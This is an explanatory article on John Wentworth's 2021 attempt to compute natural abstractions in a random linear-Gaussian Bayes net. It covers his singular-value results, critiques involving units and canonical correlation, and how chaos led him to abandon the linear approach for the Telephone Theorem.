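# John Wentworth's 2021 attempt to compute natural abstractions with a linear approximation

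## What was to be computed, and why a linear model came first

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why people can think in terms of trees, gears and gases without keeping track of atoms. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), set out to test it in 2021. In *Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation*, he took a random network of 50,000 variables and asked how few numbers could summarise the information in one region about another region far away. He found that about three were enough, but he dropped the method within five months.

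### The hypothesis

Wentworth's earlier essay *Anatomy of a Gear* contains the simplest example. Recording how each atom is moving in a gear with n atoms takes 3n numbers. Neighbouring atoms vibrate together to some degree, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so the vibrations in one small patch of metal carry almost no information about those in a patch on the far side. The average motion of the patch, however, gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, and hence of the average motion in every other patch and in the other gears of the gearbox. For predictions about anything far away, one number (the rotation speed, or the rotation angle if one wants positions) can replace the 3n numbers. Predicting the sound a piece of metal makes when struck still requires information about the vibrations.

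Wentworth uses "information at a distance" to mean what the state of one part of a system reveals about parts far from it in space, in time, or along a chain of causes. His earlier *What is Abstraction?* tried to define abstraction by starting with a detailed model and a set of queries, then keeping exactly the information relevant to those queries. He recognized that anyone free to choose the queries could make any map an abstraction of any territory by choosing only those the map answers. Using distance solves this problem at least in part, because the queries are now whatever one might ask about distant parts of the system, though someone still has to decide where a region ends and how far counts as far.

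Wentworth's announcement of the project, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides the hypothesis into three claims. One of them, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Experiments have to determine how many fewer, and a summary with nearly as many numbers as the system has atoms would not be useful.

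Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. A reader of Wentworth's later progress report, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021), thought this must be wrong as stated. If people already had the right summaries in their heads, science would be easy, but it is notoriously difficult. The reader suggested claiming only that some natural abstractions are human-compatible. That would probably be enough for Wentworth's purposes, provided the things people care about are among those abstractions.

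The third claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth considered this the more mathematical part and hoped eventually to prove theorems about it. He gave an informal argument for it in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples, whereas by his rough count a learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need something like 2 to the power of a million examples. So the baby must already favour a small set of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions would explain which ones. However, babies share a brain design, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Wentworth also conceded in the interview that good performance alone does not guarantee convergence,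 since a system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt the results, and still behave optimally. He expected systems to converge on natural abstractions partly because selection favours strategies that keep working when the data change a little.

The natural abstraction hypothesis mattered to Wentworth for alignment because people value things like trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to define these in terms of low-level physics. If the hypothesis is true, AI systems will reliably learn roughly the same concepts as people, and researchers could specify those concepts precisely and look for them inside the systems.

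### The project of April 2021

Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on the project. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $35,000 for "developing tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis", according to its grant report *May 2021*. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, was interested in what Wentworth had called alignment by default, the possibility that trained models might learn human concepts unprompted and that some of them might turn out aligned without special effort. Hubinger thought that whether this was true was highly relevant to strategy, though he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about it.

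The long-term goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment from a fairly general class and presents them in a standard form. The final test of the hypothesis would be to apply the algorithm to the real world and see whether it produces recognisable human concepts.

Before that, Wentworth had three kinds of experiment in mind, one for each claim. For abstractability, he would run a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and check whether information at a distance is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, he would run a similar simulation and check whether a person would recognise the summaries. For convergence, he would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions in what it had learned. He meant to use the results to suggest theorems,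 then run further experiments on cases the theorems did not cover.

The first two kinds of experiment require an algorithm that can compute, from a simulation's low-level variables, what information one region carries about a distant one. The third requires it less directly, because the experimenter has to know the environment's abstractions beforehand. The algorithm therefore had to come first. It could be approximate, and it only had to be general enough for a reasonable variety of realistic systems.

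### Why brute force fails

Wentworth modelled the world as a Bayes net, which is a directed graph without loops in which each random variable depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and on its own noise. If X is the set of variables in one region and Y the set in a distant region, computing the abstraction means finding which states of X lead to the same probability distribution over Y. A summary of X can merge two states x and x′ if they give identical distributions, because no observation of Y can help to tell them apart, but it must otherwise keep them separate. The smallest adequate summary is a label for each class of states that give the same distribution. In the gear, all the atomic motions that amount to the same rotation form one class.

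The direct way to compute one of these distributions is to account for everything else in the network. With Z for all the remaining variables,

$$P(Y=y \mid X=x)=\int P(Y=y,\, Z=z \mid X=x)\,dz ,$$

and the integral has as many dimensions as Z has variables. With a coarse grid of ten values per variable, a hundred variables already make 10^100 terms, and one has to repeat the sum for every x and y of interest.

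Cleverer methods help in particular networks, but nobody expects an efficient one that works for all of them. Computing the distribution of some variables in an arbitrary Bayes net given the values of others is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. These are problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which is the question in the better-known class NP.

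Computing a probability in a Bayes net can require solving a counting problem. For example, the top variables can be n fair coin flips, the variables below them can work out a logical formula step by step, and the last variable can be the formula's truth value. The probability that the last variable is true is then the number of coin settings that satisfy the formula, divided by 2^n, so anyone who can compute the probability can count the solutions. Wentworth concluded from the hardness result that typical cases may still be manageable, but that one needs heuristics and approximations from the start.

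Even writing the answer down is a problem. The *Project Update* gives the example of a chair, where the task is to find the distribution over the states of some small patches of wood, given the states of other patches elsewhere in the chair. An explicit table needs roughly as many entries as the number of states per patch raised to the number of patches. With ten states per patch and twenty patches, that is 10^20 entries.

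### What a linear-Gaussian network makes easy

Both difficulties disappear if every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. If v is the vector of all the variables in such a linear-Gaussian network, W the matrix of weights and ε the vector of noise terms, then v = Wv + ε, so v = (I − W)⁻¹ε, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because the graph has no loops. Every variable is thus a weighted sum of Gaussian noise terms, so the joint distribution is also Gaussian, and the averages and covariances (how strongly each pair of variables rises and falls together) describe it completely. Integrating out the variables in between only requires ignoring their rows and columns in the covariance matrix. Describing the distribution of twenty patches of wood with one number each now requires 20 averages and 210 variances and covariances.

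For two distant regions X and Y, the relevant part is the cross-covariance matrix C, which has a row for each variable in X, a column for each variable in Y, and their covariances as entries. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so C captures all the dependence between the regions. Variables that are not jointly Gaussian can be dependent even when their covariance is zero. For example, if u is a standard Gaussian variable and w = u², their covariance is zero although u completely determines w.

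Suppose for simplicity that all averages are zero, and write Σ for the covariance matrix of X with itself. The standard formula for Gaussian variables gives Y, once X = x is known, the average

$$C^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$$

and a spread that does not depend on x at all. The state of X can only shift the average of Y. Two states therefore belong to the same class exactly when this expression comes out the same for both, and the number of independent quantities in it is the rank of C, that is, the number of linearly independent rows. The rank is the size of the summary.

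Wentworth computed the summary variables by singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into pairs of directions. Here, each pair has one direction among the X variables and one among the Y variables, and a strength called its singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. He used each X-direction with a nonzero singular value as the weights for one summary variable.

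A case small enough to do by hand, not one of Wentworth's, goes as follows. X consists of three independent variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with variance 1. Somewhere in between lies m = x₁ + x₂ + noise, and the distant region is Y = (m, 2m). Both x₁ and x₂ have covariance 1 with m and 2 with 2m, while x₃ has no covariance with either, so

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row repeats the first and the third is all zeros, so the matrix has rank 1. Its only nonzero singular value is √10, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The corresponding X-direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the summary is proportional to x₁ + x₂. The states (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, −3) both have x₁ + x₂ = 1, so they give the same distribution over Y.

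A second distant region that also depends only on m, say (3m, −m), has a cross-covariance matrix with rows (3, −1), (3, −1) and (0, 0). The singular value changes to √20, but the X-direction is again (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the summary is the same. The hypothesis requires this agreement as much as it requires low rank, because if every distant region needed a different summary, there would be no single concept for different minds to converge on. The agreement would fail for a region containing m and a noisy copy of x₃, whose matrix would have rank 2, with x₃ as a second summary variable.

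In the example, the variables in X are independent and have equal variance, so Σ drops out of the formula. In other cases, the SVD of C still gives the right number of summary variables, but the weights can be wrong. Suppose X has two variables, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ equal to x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and Y is x₁ plus separate noise. Both variables have covariance 1 with Y, so the SVD weights them equally, even though x₂ adds no information about Y once x₁ is known. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects this by putting all the weight on x₁. *Computing Natural Abstractions* omits this step, but its main result, the number of dimensions, does not depend on it.

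Wentworth expected the linear model to approximate real, nonlinear systems well wherever the dynamics are smooth and the noise is small, since a smooth curve looks straight close up and small noise keeps each variable near its usual value. He asked readers to picture a solid object in a heat bath (surroundings that hold it at a steady temperature), with small chunks pushing and pulling elastically on their neighbours while thermal motion buffets them all. This picture leaves out chaotic systems, in which small disturbances grow, and that omission later ended the approach.

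Starting with a linear model was also practical, because Wentworth had run the linear experiment shortly before he announced the project and knew it worked. He hoped to extend it to more complicated systems through local linear approximations and to learn from quick experiments, using the linear case mainly as a source of hints for a more general theory. The algebra gives a way to measure the size of a summary, but it does not establish how small the summary will be in a large random network, where no single variable like m sits between two regions.

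## The simulation and what it found

Wentworth built his network on a Delaunay triangulation, which joins scattered points in a plane into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Each of the 50,000 points became a variable, and each edge became an arrow from parent to child. He drew the weight on every arrow from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and gave every variable its own Gaussian noise. He chose this graph because most pairs of points in it are far apart, as in physical space. If the points fill a square, the square is about 220 points wide, so an influence must pass through many variables to cross it.

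He then picked three centres at random and took all the variables within a few steps of each. Neighbourhood 1 contained 109 variables, neighbourhood 2 contained 129, and neighbourhood 3 contained a similar number. He computed the cross-covariance matrix between neighbourhoods 1 and 2 and factored it by SVD, then did the same for neighbourhoods 1 and 3. Either matrix could have had around a hundred nonzero singular values, and a summary of neighbourhood 1 would then have been almost as large as the neighbourhood itself.

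### Three numbers, or seven

*Computing Natural Abstractions* has a table of the ten largest singular values for each pair, with each value also given as a fraction of the pair's largest.

| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Fraction of largest | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Fraction of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 1 | 7.5 × 10^11 | 1 |
| 2 | 122 | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 5.9 × 10^10 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 3.2 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 3.3 × 10^-4 |
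| 4 | 0.0010 | 1.7 × 10^-9 | 2,239 | 3.0 × 10^-9 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 3.4 × 10^-10 | 14.6 | 1.9 × 10^-11 |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-11 | 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^-12 |
| 7 | 5.3 × 10^-6 | 8.9 × 10^-12 | 0.10 | 1.4 × 10^-13 |
| 8 | 4.9 × 10^-10 | 8.3 × 10^-16 | 0.018 | 2.4 × 10^-14 |
| 9 | 2.6 × 10^-10 | 4.3 × 10^-16 | 5.9 × 10^-4 | 7.9 × 10^-16 |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10^-10 | 3.6 × 10^-16 | 3.5 × 10^-4 | 4.7 × 10^-16 |

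Because of rounding, a computer almost never returns exactly zero for a singular value that should be zero, so one has to choose a cut-off. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and Wentworth assumed that a calculation like this one often loses half of them, so he trusted fractions down to about 10^-8. Three values in each list are above that cut-off. He reported at most seven nonzero values for the first pair and at most eight for the second, and "probably more like 3" for both.

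His cut-off is stricter than the usual one. According to LAPACK's *Further Details*, part of the manual for a standard library of matrix routines, the error in each computed singular value is at most about 10^-16 times the largest value, multiplied by a factor that grows modestly with the size of the matrix. NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, by default counts a value as nonzero if it exceeds the largest value times the longer side of the matrix times 2.2 × 10^-16. By that rule both matrices have rank 7, which is still small compared with 109, though the eighth value for neighbourhoods 1 and 3 is only just below the cut-off. However, these rules only cover errors made during the SVD. The covariances came from a long calculation over 50,000 variables, and errors there could justify Wentworth's caution.

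He also compared the directions that the two decompositions gave for neighbourhood 1. The first two had correlations of about 0.996. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest looked like noise. So a summary of about three variables seemed to work for both distant neighbourhoods, and two of the three variables were the same.

Other runs of the script gave similar results, sometimes with 2, 4 or 5 summary variables and with more or fewer of them matching. The main failures came when the random number generator picked two neighbourhoods that overlapped or were very close together. Wentworth had expected success for months, and told a commenter that he had given a talk containing all the ideas the previous December.

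The experiment tests one of the natural abstraction hypothesis's three claims, abstractability, in an artificial world. It does not test human-compatibility, since random weights on a random mesh have no everyday concepts to compare with. It also does not test convergence, since Wentworth trained no learners. The matching directions show only that there might be a shared summary for learners to find.

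### Boundaries, graphs and weights

The outermost variables of a neighbourhood always provide an easy summary of it. They form a Markov blanket, meaning that once their values are known, the interior variables give no further information about the outside. This boundary is the same for every distant neighbourhood, so Wentworth had to check whether the summary he had found was just the boundary. He fixed a centre and widened the neighbourhood step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, while the number of summary variables stayed flat.

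In a comment, Wentworth guessed that some generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem explained this. The original theorem concerns estimating a distribution's parameters from a growing number of independent samples. A summary of fixed size can hold everything relevant only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, for which the sample mean and variance are enough. Wentworth later extended the theorem to sparse Bayes nets in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. The extended version assumes that a small summary exists and derives the form of the distribution, so it does not explain why the summary in the experiment was small.

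The choice of graph made more difference. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the kind of random graph mathematicians use most, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being joined. The longest distance in such a graph grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so almost no nodes are far apart. Wentworth expected these graphs to abstract badly and thought them a poor model of the physical world, where intermediate variables usually carry interactions between distant ones. They worked "surprisingly well", but the summaries had 10 or 12 variables, and the directions matched only some of the time.

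One commenter pointed out that a plane amounts to one dimension of space and one of time, where streams of information cannot cross, and asked whether Wentworth had tried two or three dimensions of space. Wentworth replied that Erdős–Rényi graphs naturally embed in quite high dimensions, so ordinary space should work at least as well as those graphs did. This is only modest reassurance, because the runs on those graphs produced larger summaries and unreliable matching. Another reader doubted that the summary would stay the same size in two or three dimensions as the neighbourhood grew, and nobody in the discussion reported a run that tested this.

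Living things and machines raise a different problem, because many of their parts are adjusted to keep some quantity under control. A commenter suggested imitating this in the network by choosing two variables, one upstream of the other, and setting the upstream one's weights to keep the downstream one near zero. With many such controllers, the network might contain coordinated patterns that random weights almost never produce. Wentworth expected optimisation to favour particular abstractions, because an optimiser whose goal depends on some function of a region will make information about that function available wherever it is needed. He said he had not worked out all the mathematics.

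Wentworth set the weights at the boundary between two cases he called boring because each guarantees a small summary. If the weights are too small, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and if they are too large, one giant component (a single pattern of variation) dominates the whole system. He argued that if the system abstracts well at the boundary, it should abstract well everywhere.

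The published numbers suggest that the boundary is not very far from the giant component. A large triangulation has about three edges per point, so each variable has three parents on average. With weights of variance 2/3, a variable with three parents has an expected variance of twice its parents' average variance, plus its own noise. Rare large cases dominate this expected value, so the typical variance may grow slowly or not at all, and the calculation does not contradict where Wentworth placed the boundary. It helps explain covariances as large as 10^11. The leading singular value is about 4,900 times the second for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, but only 13 times the second for neighbourhoods 1 and 3. By size alone, the larger ratio looks much like the case he dismissed as boring.

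### Large covariances and large amounts of information

The size of a covariance alone can mislead, however, because it depends on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its covariance with every other variable a thousand times larger without changing the information it carries.

An example constructed for the purpose, not taken from Wentworth, shows how badly this can go. Let u, v, e and e′ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The near region is X = (u, v), and the far region consists of

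$$Y_1 = 10^4(u+e), \qquad Y_2 = 10^{-5}(v+0.1e').$$

The singular values of the cross-covariance matrix are 10^4 and 10^-5. Their ratio is 10^-9, so Wentworth's cut-off would discard v as rounding error. But v carries 3.3 bits of information about the far region, because Y₂ is an almost perfect copy of v in small units. The variable he would keep carries 0.5 bits, because Y₁ is half noise.

Canonical correlation analysis, which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, avoids the problem. It looks for a weighted sum of the X variables and a weighted sum of the Y variables that correlate as strongly as possible, then for the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One can compute it by rescaling each region so that every direction has variance 1 and applying the SVD after that. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis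 and Beyond*, show that the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … do not change under any invertible linear change of units within either region. For Gaussian variables they also determine the mutual information, the amount that each region reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \log_2\left(1-\rho_i^2\right).$$

In the example, ρ² is 0.5 for u and about 0.99 for v, which gives the figures of 0.5 and 3.3 bits. Karakasis and Saad describe the same problem in mobile networks. Two base stations receive a weak signal from a phone at the edge between their cells, masked by much stronger signals from phones close to one station or the other. Any method that ranks signals by strength discards the weak signal, which is the only one the stations share.

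Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, derived the best possible summary of X when its size is penalized. A parameter β sets the weight of each bit of information about Y relative to each bit used to describe X. The best summary is a set of weighted sums of X, with added noise, along the canonical correlation directions. A direction enters the summary when β exceeds 1/ρ². In the example, v enters first, at about 1.01, and u enters at 2, the reverse of their order in the SVD. This gives a principled way to decide how many summary variables to keep, since the number depends on β rather than on the computer's numerical precision.

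The problem of units also affects the matching directions. Suppose that neighbourhood 1 contains two independent variables, p with variance 1,000,000 and q with variance 1. One distant variable is 0.01p + 10q plus noise, and another is 0.01p − 10q plus noise, so p and q contribute equally to the variance of each. Their covariances with (p, q) are (10,000, 10) and (10,000, −10), so the SVD gives nearly the same direction in both cases, dominated by p. Yet the summaries needed, 0.01p + 10q and 0.01p − 10q, are uncorrelated. Wentworth's correlations of 0.996 could be partly due to whatever varies most inside neighbourhood 1.

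A commenter raised a related issue by asking whether principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of variables varies most, would give the same summary from neighbourhood 1 alone. Wentworth thought it roughly would if the neighbourhood was large enough to contain several chunks far from one another, because information that travels far inside the neighbourhood is also likely to travel beyond it. The commenter agreed, but expected PCA on a small neighbourhood to mix in internal dynamics that are invisible from outside. Neither reported making the comparison, which would have shown how much the matching directions merely reflect the neighbourhood's own largest variations.

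The published values give some idea of how much the choice of units matters. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so in at least one of neighbourhoods 1 and 3, some weighted sum of the variables (with squared weights adding to 1) has a variance of at least 7.5 × 10^11. Subtracting the weighted sum of a variable's parents from that variable leaves only its own noise. If that noise has variance 1 (the post gives no figure), directions within a neighbourhood can differ in variance by a factor of hundreds of billions.

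This doesn't matter much for neighbourhoods 1 and 2. Every variable has its own noise, so a weighted sum of the same kind can hardly have a standard deviation below about 0.2, as a rough estimate for weights of this size. The 10^-8 cut-off discards covariances below about 0.006, which correspond to correlations of at most 0.006/(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.15, or less than 0.02 bits per direction. So the summary of three variables probably holds nearly everything relevant. For neighbourhoods 1 and 3, the same cut-off discards covariances of up to 7,500, and the argument fails. The fourth direction there, with a covariance of 2,239, could carry a great deal of information or almost none. Similarly, the second direction for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 may be just as informative as the first, even though its covariance is 4,900 times smaller. Canonical correlations would settle both questions, but Wentworth did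 not report them.

### Exact rank or fast decay

The other singular values might be exactly zero or just too small for the computer to register. Wentworth did not work out which, but the exact rank follows from the graph by a theorem in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2008). A trek between two variables is a pair of directed paths from a common source, one leading to each variable, and either path may have length zero. The covariance of the two variables is the sum, over all treks between them, of the noise variance at the trek's source multiplied by the weights along both paths.

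The rank for regions X and Y is at most the smallest number of nodes needed to block every trek between them. Some nodes are chosen to block the paths that end in X and some to block the paths that end in Y, and blocking a trek on one side is enough. The rank equals this smallest number except for special combinations of weights, which random normal weights avoid with probability one. In the earlier example, everything passed through m, so blocking m was enough and the rank was 1.

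Three nodes would be a very tight bottleneck for a mesh. On a regular triangular grid, 127 points lie within six steps of a centre, counting the centre itself, and 36 of them are on the outer ring. If the arrows did not matter, cutting off such a neighbourhood would take roughly a whole ring of points. The arrows do rule out many routes, because a trek has to follow them away from its source on both sides. The post does not say how Wentworth directed the edges, so his description alone does not determine the size of the bottleneck.

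The other possible explanation is fast decay. An influence crossing the mesh passes through many layers of random weights, roughly like a vector multiplied by a long series of random matrices. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) reviews Oseledec's theorem that each singular value of such a product grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate as the series gets longer. Unless the rates are equal, the largest value is soon much larger than the rest. The mesh matches this description only loosely, since its layers are irregular and new noise enters at every node. Still, if decay is responsible, more precise arithmetic should reveal more nonzero values, and moving the neighbourhoods further apart should leave fewer above any given cut-off.

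Wentworth's values show signs of both a bottleneck and decay. For neighbourhoods 1 and 2, the fifth, sixth and seventh values each differ from the previous value by a factor of 2 to 20. The eighth is about 11,000 times smaller than the seventh, at the limit of double precision. A bottleneck of exactly seven nodes would produce such a drop, with decay pushing four of the seven values below 10^-8. For neighbourhoods 1 and 3, no comparable drop appears near the rounding limit, but the fourth value is about 112,000 times smaller than the third. This gap is the best support in the data for the number three, and it does not depend on the exact cut-off.

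Specialists in spatial statistics would not have been surprised by low rank over long distances. *Estimating Hierarchically Rank Structured Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes it as a common property of matrices that represent interactions across space, which researchers have long used to compress covariance matrices. The more distinctive prediction of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that different distant regions require the same summary. The post's evidence for this is the two matching directions and a general statement that other runs looked similar.

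### Uses Wentworth had in mind

Wentworth also suggested two direct uses for the linear method. One was to examine machine-learning systems by computing covariances between distant parts of a model's computation. He thought few models would qualify, because linear approximations would have to work very well, the variables would ideally be Gaussian, and the computation would have to be large and deep enough for most of its parts to lie far apart. For a model that met these conditions, he thought the method could be a very powerful transparency tool.

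A commenter had been designing a similar method for neural networks, using the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each activation responds to a small change in each input. The method would find modules that respond to different properties of an input, then vary the input to show a user what each module does. But in a deep network, a few dominant directions could arise from depth alone. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) derives exponential rates of the kind in Oseledec's theorem for a random-matrix model of such Jacobians. A small summary would therefore be weak evidence that the network had learned a concept, unless an untrained network of the same depth needed a larger summary.

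The other use was to discover abstractions in physical systems automatically. Wentworth expected the method to work there without modification, as long as the noise starts small and stays small. He wrote that in practice this mostly requires some kind of friction in most of the system's degrees of freedom, so that disturbances die away.

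## Why chaos ended the linear approach

In September 2021, five months after publishing the experiment, Wentworth reported that his plan to extend the linear method to more complicated systems had failed sooner than he expected. He called the linear approach a "nonstarter".

The experiment's results still held. *Computing Natural Abstractions* had recommended the method only for systems with small noise and no chaos. But Wentworth, who had written about chaos before he ran the experiment, thought it was central to abstraction, so a method that could never handle it was of little use to him.

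### What chaos erases

Wentworth's standard example of chaos is a row of frictionless billiard balls, each knocked into the next. Each collision multiplies a small error in direction by about L/2R, where L is the distance between balls and R is their radius. With balls ten diameters apart the factor is 10, so an error of a millionth of a degree grows to one degree after six collisions, and the balls' positions soon become unpredictable.

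The balls' total energy remains predictable because collisions conserve it, so an error in the initial estimate does not grow. A gas is roughly a box of such balls. Its energy, volume and number of molecules still help to predict its state far in the future, but chaos erases all other information about its initial state. Physicists use the same three quantities to describe an ideal gas. Wentworth concluded that a natural abstraction is a summary of the information that survives, so to compute one he had to work out what chaos erases.

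Wentworth hoped to do this with something like a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. If the exponent is λ, two trajectories that start a tiny distance d apart are about d·e^(λt) apart after time t. A linear approximation around a point gives the rate of separation near that point, so he expected to calculate these rates locally and deduce the abstractions from them, at least for some reasonable class of chaotic systems.

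### Why a small region is not enough

Wentworth's argument against this, which he called hand-wavy, was that a chaotic trajectory eventually comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point without ever repeating exactly. A linear approximation describes only a small box around one point. Trajectories leave the box and make a long loop before returning, and the loop can't be inferred from what happens inside the box. The approximation can therefore be used to measure how quickly trajectories separate within the box, but not to determine whether the system is chaotic or which information it will erase.

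Two simple systems, not taken from Wentworth, illustrate this. In the first, a point on an infinite line moves from x to 2x at every step. In the second, a point on a circle of circumference 1 moves from x to 2x modulo 1, which means doubling x and dropping any whole turns. Both maps have slope 2 everywhere, so both have a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Suppose each step also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and someone who sees only the latest position wants to know where the point started.

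On the line, this is easy. Dividing the position after n steps by 2^n gives

$$\frac{x_n}{2^n}=x_0+\frac{\varepsilon_1}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon_2}{4}+\dots+\frac{\varepsilon_n}{2^n},$$

where the ε's are the noise terms. Later noise counts for less and less, and the total error never exceeds a standard deviation of 0.001/√3, or about 0.0006, however long one waits.

On the circle, the observer does not know how many whole turns the map has dropped, so after n steps, 2^n evenly spaced starting points fit the same final position. After ten steps there are 1,024 of them, about 0.001 apart. Each has an uncertainty of 0.0006 around it, so together they cover the circle almost evenly. If the point is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, the latest position carries this many bits of information about the start:

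| Steps | Line | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.0000015 |

Writing the position in binary also shows the loss. Doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and on the circle the digit that crosses the binary point disappears. Noise of 0.001 changes the digits from about the tenth place onwards, so after ten steps almost every digit that matters has come from noise.

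A linear-Gaussian network built from the local slopes would be the same chain of variables for both systems, with a weight of 2 on every arrow. The method would therefore give one summary variable in each case, which is right for the line but wrong for the circle.

Adding a conserved quantity makes the error worse. Suppose each system also has a constant energy E, which initially varies across systems as much as x does. On the circle, chaos soon erases the initial x, leaving E as the entire summary. But in the linear model, the covariance between the initial and final x doubles at every step, while the covariance for E stays the same. After 27 steps the ratio of the two covariances exceeds 10^8, so the cut-off Wentworth used in April would keep x and discard E as rounding error.

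The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses a map like the one on the line to show that instability alone does not make a system chaotic. Multiplying by 1.1 at each step drives nearby points apart, but they never return. The philosopher Robert Batterman, whose view the entry discusses, therefore regards a stretching-and-folding mechanism as necessary for chaos. Only the map on the circle both stretches and folds.

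Returning close to the start is not enough for fast erasure either. If each step rotates the circle by a fixed irrational fraction of a turn, every trajectory comes back arbitrarily close to its start, but neighbouring points stay the same distance apart. With the same noise as before, rotation would take about 350,000 steps to erase the start as thoroughly as doubling does in ten. Wentworth emphasises the return in his informal argument, but fast erasure also requires stretching the distances between neighbouring points.

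Another method could use many linear approximations. The doubling map on the circle consists of two straight pieces, so one could follow each piece separately and keep track of the dropped turns. But the number of pieces doubles with every step, reaching over a million after twenty steps, so the method requires the exponentially growing computation that the linear approximation was supposed to avoid.

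A later essay, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, returns to the problem without relying on physical dynamics. It considers a function from a million bits to one bit, chosen at random from all such functions. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of its input bits can predict the output hardly better than by guessing, since those bits are expected to give less than 10^-15 bits of information about it. Almost all functions are this sensitive to missing inputs, and conserved quantities such as energy are rare exceptions. The essay poses the problem of finding a general way to identify the insensitive quantities of any given function, which is much the same task Wentworth had hoped to do with local slopes.

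### The objection about loops

A commenter on the September report argued that chaos requires feedback between variables. The April network had no loops, so it could not have shown chaos. The commenter suggested linear systems with feedback as a middle step between that network and chaotic systems, and added that many useful systems are not chaotic. In April, a reader of *Computing Natural Abstractions* had made the related suggestion of repeating the same causal structure over time.

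Chaos cannot appear in the April network because every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. Linear feedback would have the same limitation, since it can stretch distances but cannot fold trajectories back. The lack of loops is not really the obstacle, because one can unroll feedback over time. If today's position affects tomorrow's, the graph has an arrow from each day to the next and no loops. The doubling map on the circle, which is chaotic, is a chain of this kind.

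The point about useful systems is stronger. Information can disappear without chaos. If each step halves x and adds noise, the starting value soon becomes unrecoverable, and the linear method handles this case correctly. Experiments on vibrating solids or damped machines could therefore have gone ahead. Wentworth replied that his argument about chaos predated a result he called the Telephone Theorem, which applies to chaotic systems but is far more general. He did not take up the suggested middle step.

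### The Telephone Theorem

After the linear approach failed, Wentworth had no obvious experiment to run, so he went back to theory. He looked for ways to generalise the tools physicists use to summarise chaotic systems, especially conserved quantities. An early result seemed to apply only to deterministic systems, so he set it aside as a dead end. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that the result also applied to systems with noise.

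*The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Wentworth imagines a series of Markov blankets around some part of the world, each enclosing the one before, like layers of air around a toaster. If the layers have states M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, any information M₃ contains about M₁ must have passed through M₂. The same is true for each layer further out, so the layers form a Markov chain.

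The mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ can never increase with n, because a later layer cannot recover what an earlier one has lost. It also cannot fall below zero. If it starts out finite it must therefore approach a limit, and near the limit each further layer loses almost nothing. Wentworth then proved that two successive layers carry exactly the same information about M₁ only if there are functions for which

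$$f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

with probability 1, and these functions carry all of that information. He called such an equation a deterministic constraint. For a box of gas, where the layers are snapshots at successive times, conservation of energy is one.

The equation may hold only in the limit. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error in every cut. No single string gives the original length exactly, but the average length in each generation gets closer and closer to the average in the next, and it ends up as accurate as a single cut from the original. Similarly, on the doubling line, successive values of xₙ/2ⁿ differ by less and less, so this quantity carries the information about the starting point. On the circle, no information about the starting point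 survives, and the functions approach constants.

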